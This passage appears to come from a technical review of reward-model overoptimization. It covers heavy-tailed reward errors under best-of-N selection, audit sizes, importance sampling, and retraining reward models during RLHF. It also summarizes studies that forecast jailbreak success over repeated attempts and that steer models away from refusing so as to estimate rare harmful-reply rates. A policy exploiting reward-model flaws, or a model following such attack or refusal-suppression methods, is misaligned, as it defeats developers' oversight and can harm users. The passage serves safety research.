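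The two findings are compatible. Kwa and colleagues did not score programs, and nobody has published the shape of Starling's score tail on programs. That tail could be heavier, but a heavy tail alone would not make Starling's picks worse than random. A normal tail would not have prevented this loss, because Starling gives wrong programs higher scores than correct ones.

### Predicting where a smaller N helps

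Gui and colleagues then tested whether developers can use tail excess to decide when to limit N. They split each combination's prompts in half. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they chose the best N from that half and measured the gain over N = 32 in the other. They then swapped the halves, which made 130 tests. Choosing and testing on different prompts prevents a lucky choice from looking like a real improvement.

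In nine tests, eight in programming and one in graduate-level science, the N chosen on one half gave a clear gain on the other. To compare tail excess with other predictors of such gains, they calculated each predictor's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen test with a clear gain above a randomly chosen test without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
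|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The difference between the first two is 0.012, with an interval of −0.003 to 0.042, so in this data ordinary rank accuracy does about as well as a measure designed for the top of the ranking. The reward models that failed at the top also ranked badly everywhere, so either measure detects them. The data contain no clear case like the invented example above, with good ranking overall and a bad top 1 percent. The earlier simulation, with a rank accuracy of 82.8 percent, showed that such cases are possible.

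Pools of 32 responses could hardly have revealed one, because the top four responses are the top eighth of the ranking and even the single highest is the top 3 percent. The nine successes also come almost entirely from one task, so the comparison is closer to a test of whether each measure can identify a few bad reward models on code.

The poor result for the spread of the top scores matters more for tail measurement. A developer can compute the spread, like a tail index, without correct answers, but it did no better than guessing. The spread isn't a tail index, so this result doesn't show that a careful tail fit would fail too. But a tail fit also uses only the scores, so it has the same basic limitation.

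Limiting N raised accuracy by an average of 0.092 in the six programming combinations and 0.0085 over all 65. A softer selection rule, which favors higher-ranked responses without always taking the top one, did about equally well, with gains of 0.092 and 0.0068. The best N was 1 for four of the six reward models, so much of the benefit came from not using the reward model on code at all.

### A tail plot for wrong answers

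The theory in the same paper suggests a more direct test. A wrong answer has V = 0, so its score is the error itself. Gui and colleagues recommend a log-survival plot of wrong answers' scores. If errors are independent of correctness, whether the curve keeps getting steeper, becomes straight or flattens out shows which of the three limits for best-of-N applies.

The paper and its appendices contain no such plot for any real reward model. Gui and colleagues explain that the 32 responses per prompt in the public data were too few. Their own pools of 256 answers are not much better, because if half the answers to a problem are wrong, the top 5 percent of the wrong ones is about six answers. Combining problems would bring back the difficulty that reward models can add a different constant to each prompt's scores. The 10,000 answers per problem that Yano and colleagues collected would be more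 suitable. If half were wrong, the top 5 percent of those would be 250 answers, and a fitted ξ near zero would have a standard error of about 0.06.

A plot of incorrect replies alone could also mislead. In the earlier example, errors had standard deviation 1.5 on incorrect replies and 1 on correct ones. The curve for incorrect replies keeps getting steeper, which looks safe even though a reply that scores 5 is correct only 12 percent of the time. Plotting correct and incorrect replies on the same axes would reveal the problem, because the curve for correct replies falls much faster.

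### Mistakes in the answer key

Checking against known answers is more reliable than human grading, but it still produces errors. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss edge cases and that automatic checks in mathematics often recognize only some valid responses. Frick and colleagues found some programming instructions ambiguous, so they added the standard tests to the prompts as examples and graded with a larger set of tests. For mathematics they used a symbolic solver, which treats 1¾ and 7/4 as the same answer. Gui and colleagues graded their own MATH-500 answers by exact matching, which is more likely to reject a correct answer in an unusual form. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, but also noted that some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

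The effect depends on how common correct answers are. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If a share p of all answers is correct, the share of accepted answers that are really correct is

t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p)).

With t = 1 and f = 0.02, the share of "correct" labels that are right is 85 percent when one answer in ten is correct, but only 34 percent when one in a hundred is. On very hard problems, most of the "correct" labels could be wrong. Dropping the prompts with few correct answers, as Frick and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

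If the checker's error rates are the same at every score rank, its mistakes multiply the tail excess by t − f, where t is the share of correct programs that pass and f is the share of wrong programs that pass. This shrinks the tail excess but doesn't change its sign. With t = 0.98 and f = 0.05, a true value of −0.10 would appear as −0.093. Error rates that change with rank can reverse the sign. Suppose 60 percent of all programs are correct but only 55 percent of the top ones are, and t is still 0.98, but the tests pass 5 percent of wrong programs overall and 20 percent of the more polished wrong programs at the top. The measured shares are then 61 percent overall and 63 percent at the top, so a true tail excess of −0.05 appears as +0.02. Researchers could check for this by running more tests on the top-ranked programs that passed.

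## Why the tail that optimization reaches is hard to sample in advance

The checks against known answers used between 32 and 10,000 outputs per prompt. Best-of-N depends mostly on the top 1/N of the base policy's outputs, so a pool of 32 gives almost no information about what a search over 1,000 would select. Reinforcement learning is even harder to check in advance, because a trained policy can produce outputs that the base policy would almost never write.

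### How large an audit has to be

Suppose that one output in 100,000 is worthless but has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above everything else. A random audit of 10,000 outputs has a 90 percent chance (0.99999^10,000) of containing no such output. Best-of-100 draws one only 0.1 percent of the time, so its average quality hardly changes. Best-of-100,000 draws at least one 63 percent of the time, and then selects one. An audit that found no flawed outputs would therefore be a fair guide to the quality of best-of-100 but a poor one for best-of-100,000.

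Gui and colleagues prove a general version. If two calibration curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their best-of-N qualities differ by at most

(r_max − r_min)·(1 − (1 − δ)^N) ≤ (r_max − r_min)·N·δ,

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible quality. The factor 1 − (1 − δ)^N is the probability that at least one of the N outputs falls in that top fraction. The same bound holds when the reward model badly misjudges a random fraction δ of outputs, whatever form the mistakes take.

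A small average loss can still mean many failures. If a developer answers a million prompts with best-of-100 sampling, a flaw that appears in one of every 100,000 sampled outputs reaches about 1,000 users.

The bound also shows how large an audit must be to support a guarantee. A clean audit of K outputs rules out only rates above about 3/K, so it limits the loss at N to 3N/K of the quality range. Holding that limit to 1 percent requires K = 300·N, or 300,000 outputs for best-of-1,000. Most of the effort would go into generating and scoring the outputs, since people could again grade mainly the highest-scoring ones.

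By this rule, the 8,192 outputs per prompt that Aouad and colleagues collected could support a guarantee for a single prompt only up to N = 27. Their 128 test prompts have about a million outputs in total, enough for a guarantee on average quality over those prompts up to about N = 3,500. That guarantee would not cover a flaw that appears only on other prompts.

### Rare errors with a heavy tail

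Even a rare flaw in a reward model can eventually dominate best-of-N selection if the errors it causes are heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues consider errors that nearly always come from a light-tailed distribution but, with some small probability η, come from one with a power-law tail. However small η is, the heavy-tailed errors account for almost all sufficiently extreme scores. If quality is bounded and independent of the errors, best-of-N quality then returns to the base average as N grows, and a smaller η only means that this takes a larger N.

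The right-or-wrong example from earlier sections shows how hard such errors can be to detect. Half the replies are correct, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, except that one in 100,000 comes from a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Probability correct, all errors normal | Probability correct, with rare Student-t errors | Replies scoring higher in the second case |
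|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 in 62,000 |
| 6 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 1 in 4.9 million |
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.69 | 1 in 26 million |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.62 | 1 in 40 million |

An audit of 100,000 replies would contain about one Student-t error, which would probably be unremarkable, since 13 out of 14 such errors are below 2. A survival plot or a generalized Pareto fit would show a normal tail. That description would be good enough for every search that anyone is likely to run on this reward model, and would fail only for a method that reached scores of 7 or more.

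No finite pool can therefore rule out a later decline. For any pool size K and any tolerance, however small, Gui and colleagues take a calibration curve and change only a slice at the top of the ranking, thin enough that best-of-N quality stays within the tolerance of the original at every N up to K. Beyond K, the changed curve's best-of-N quality eventually returns to its own base average. If quality under the original curve would have kept rising to the maximum, the changed curve loses everything that selection could have gained. Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

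This is a worst-case result, and it gives no reason to expect a decline. The same construction would make a falling curve recover if it raised the thin slice instead of lowering it. The log-survival plot of wrong answers' scores that Gui and colleagues recommend cannot rule out a decline either, because the rare errors in the table would not show up until the sample reached millions.

### Reweighting base outputs to represent a trained policy

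With best-of-N, a developer can sample the tail by drawing more outputs, but reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of outputs in ways the developer doesn't know in advance. Even once the trained policy is available, outputs from the base model would be a poor substitute for outputs from the trained policy.

The standard way to use samples from one distribution to study another is importance sampling. To estimate the average of some quantity f under a new policy π from outputs y of the base policy π₀, one averages

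f(y)·π(y)/π₀(y).

Outputs that the new policy favors get large weights, and the estimate is right on average. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions it becomes accurate only when the number of samples reaches about

e^KL(π‖π₀).

With far fewer samples, the estimate for at least some quantities is very likely to be wrong.

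Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of 8.0 nats, and e^8.0 is about 3,000. This agrees with the counting argument that the audit must be roughly as large as the search. Even with an audit that large, a few outputs have most of the weight. In a pool of 10,000, the highest-scoring output alone has 82 percent of the weight for best-of-8,192, because that is its chance of being among the 8,192 drawn.

The final summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues require about 1.2 million base outputs at 14 nats and about 66 million at 18 nats.

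When base scores are normal, a policy that maximizes the score minus a KL penalty has the same score distribution shifted upward by √(2·KL) standard deviations, which is 6 for 18 nats. A sample of 10,000 base outputs is too small to cover this shifted distribution. Its highest score is only about 3.85 standard deviations above the base mean, and 98 percent of the new policy's outputs score higher. When the sample is reweighted to match the new policy, its highest-scoring output typically carries about half of the total weight.

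The weights should average 1, but in this example they would average about 0.02, which is a useful warning. Researchers often divide the weights by their sum, which removes the warning. The normalized estimate would then put all of the new policy's outputs in the range below 3.85, when only 2 percent belong there. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that normalized estimates can fail in this way, and they caution against using the sample variance to judge whether the estimate has converged.

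The threshold is approximate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorem is more precise than the formula alone, with bounds that depend on how much the logarithm of the weight varies. In the example, that logarithm has a standard deviation of 6 nats, which is a factor of about 400 in the weight, so a figure like 66 million could be off by a large factor.

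The divergence may also overstate how far a policy has moved up the range of scores. Stiennon and colleagues' trained policies had a higher divergence than best-of-N at the same average reward, so some of the divergence probably came from changes that do not raise the score. A large best-of-N pool might therefore represent the scores that a trained policy reaches, even if it contains few of the texts that the policy produces.

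The reward model's training data runs out at a similar point. For the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues, the data limit in their bound corresponds to 13.3 nats if every compared response is relevant to a new prompt, and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand is. A policy at 18 nats would exceed both limits.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

Since nobody can sample the far tail, some researchers try to predict it from the part they can sample. The most developed methods come from work on harmful outputs, where developers want to know what will happen over billions of uses.

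Each query has some probability p of making a model behave in an unwanted way. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest values of p among many more queries than they have tested. They assume that for the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the fraction of queries with a probability above p is linear in −log(−log p). They fit a straight line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to make the forecast.

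Under this assumption, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest 1 percent of queries have p above 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1 percent have p above 6 × 10⁻⁵, the factor is 0.7. The forecast is then that the riskiest 0.01 percent have p above about 0.001, and the riskiest 0.001 percent have p above about 0.009.

One test of the method used queries asking Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts based on a log-normal distribution for −log p had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude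 and were too low 72 percent of the time.

The two methods differed more when forecasting how many queries would exceed a fixed risk. On average, the straight-line method was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the log-normal method by 3.3 to 4.0. Both methods used the same queries, so the different assumption about the tail alone changed the forecast by a factor of about a thousand.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the language model, so they could measure a risk of one in a million without drawing a million outputs. Reward-model audits can't compute the probability of a bad reply with a high score this way, because such replies can take countless forms. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues did use repeated sampling, with 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries. Their method correctly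 predicted 75 percent of the time whether the highest risk would exceed one half.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the effect of more attempts instead of more queries. An attacker tries each harmful request N times, and the attack succeeds if any attempt does. The paper assumes that the success probability per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. For large N, the share of requests for which every attempt fails is then proportional to N^(−α), where α describes how many requests have a success probability close to zero.

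The forecast for N attempts multiplies the share of requests that resist n attempts by (n/N)^α. If 40 percent of requests resist 100 attempts and α is 0.2, about 25 percent should resist 1,000.

The test covered 159 requests and 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. The beta method's forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Its largest error was about 6 points, and nine of its 12 forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which treats a request that resisted all 100 attempts as impossible to break, was off by 12.04 points on average.

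The ranking of the attack methods also changed as N grew. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request succeeded less often than a trained attack on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth. Comparing two reward models at a small N could mislead a developer in the same way.

The beta assumption matters most for the requests that are hardest to break, and it is also hardest to check there. A beta distribution implies that every request will break after enough attempts, so the forecast always approaches 100 percent. If 5 percent of requests were impossible to break, 100 attempts on each would not distinguish them from requests that break once in 10,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues also note that the fitted values describe one set of requests and one attack, and may not carry over to others.

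Both methods work when the far tail continues the near one smoothly. Jones and colleagues tested theirs over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Feng and colleagues extrapolated at most about tenfold in their main comparison. In the example with rare Student-t errors, either kind of method would forecast the normal case from the scores of 100,000 replies. In best-of-N, a bad reply does harm only if it also gets the highest score, so forecasting how often a search draws bad replies would not be enough.

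### Searching for bad outputs and estimating their rate

Directed search finds extreme outputs quickly but does not show how common they are. The string that Kwa and colleagues found by adversarial search had a probability of about e^(−1340) under Llama, so no audit of Llama's ordinary output would contain it. Jones and colleagues point out that optimization can find behavior too rare to matter in practice, and can miss behavior that matters if it searches in the wrong place or gets stuck.

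Importance sampling can estimate how often a model produces rare bad outputs. Researchers modify the model so that it produces them often, sample from the modified model, and weight each output by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the modified model's. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this for harmful replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They added a vector to the model's internal activations that made it less likely to refuse, and tuned the vector's strength to keep the importance weights stable.

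The rates were too low for ordinary tests to estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely reply. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. The modified models' estimates generally agreed with direct counts and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 10⁻⁴.

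Small changes in wording had a large effect. The estimated rate for the model Phi-4 was about 10⁻⁶ for one request but 0.19 for the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. An audit of a reward model on a fixed list of prompts could miss an equally large difference, because a flaw that is negligible under one wording might be common under another.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reached much rarer events by training the modified model instead of adding a vector. On events with independent reference values and probabilities from 10⁻⁷ down to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. These events were simple, defined by the presence of particular tokens. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small and old model, 95 percent of the estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude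 (a factor of 16) of the reference, which is still informative when direct sampling would find nothing.

The weights can collapse here too. An output's weight is the product of one factor per token, so small differences between the two models compound over a long reply. Training can also concentrate the modified model on a few bad outputs that are easy to find. The samples then contain many failures, but the estimate is usually too low because it leaves out other kinds of failure.

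This approach could estimate how often a base policy writes bad replies that a reward model scores extremely high. The score would help steer the modified model toward such replies, but a judge is needed to tell bad replies from good ones. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges and list the models' mistakes as a limitation. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the reward model would miss the replies the method is supposed to count.

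### Grading outputs during training

A developer can avoid forecasting by grading the policy's outputs as training proceeds. These outputs come from the part of the tail that optimization has reached, so they need no reweighting. But grading them reveals a flaw only after the policy has begun to exploit it, or at least to sample outputs affected by it.

How much warning this gives depends on how people choose which outputs to grade. Suppose a flaw starts in one output per 100,000 and becomes three times as common between checkpoints. If people grade 100 random outputs at every checkpoint, they will probably first see the flaw when about 1 percent of outputs have it. They have a 96 percent chance of seeing it by the seventh tripling, when 2 percent do. Three triplings later, more than half of outputs have it. If the developer instead scores 10,000 outputs at every checkpoint and people grade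 the 100 with the highest scores, they have a 98 percent chance of catching the flaw by the third tripling, when fewer than one output in 3,000 has it. This assumes that flawed outputs score near the top and that graders recognize them.

Developers commonly use the new grades to retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The researchers ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

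Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but some remained after four rounds in every variant. For most variants, gains were small after the third round. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample.

Starting each new policy from the original model was robust, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if that round had overoptimized. A better reward model therefore does not always undo the damage when a flaw is found late.

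These models are small, the gold model may make the same mistakes as the reward models, and average gold scores do not show the shape of the error tail. Bukharin and colleagues got a more encouraging result with much larger reward models, where their adversarial attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining. But the attack's failure does not show how common the remaining flaws are.

Retraining the reward model also changes its errors, because the new model gives every output a new score. A tail index fitted to the first round's errors describes a reward model that the developer no longer uses. Retraining corrects the model in the region that the last policy reached, but the next policy may move to a region without corrections. Each round therefore needs its own measurement, on outputs that do not exist until the next policy has started training.
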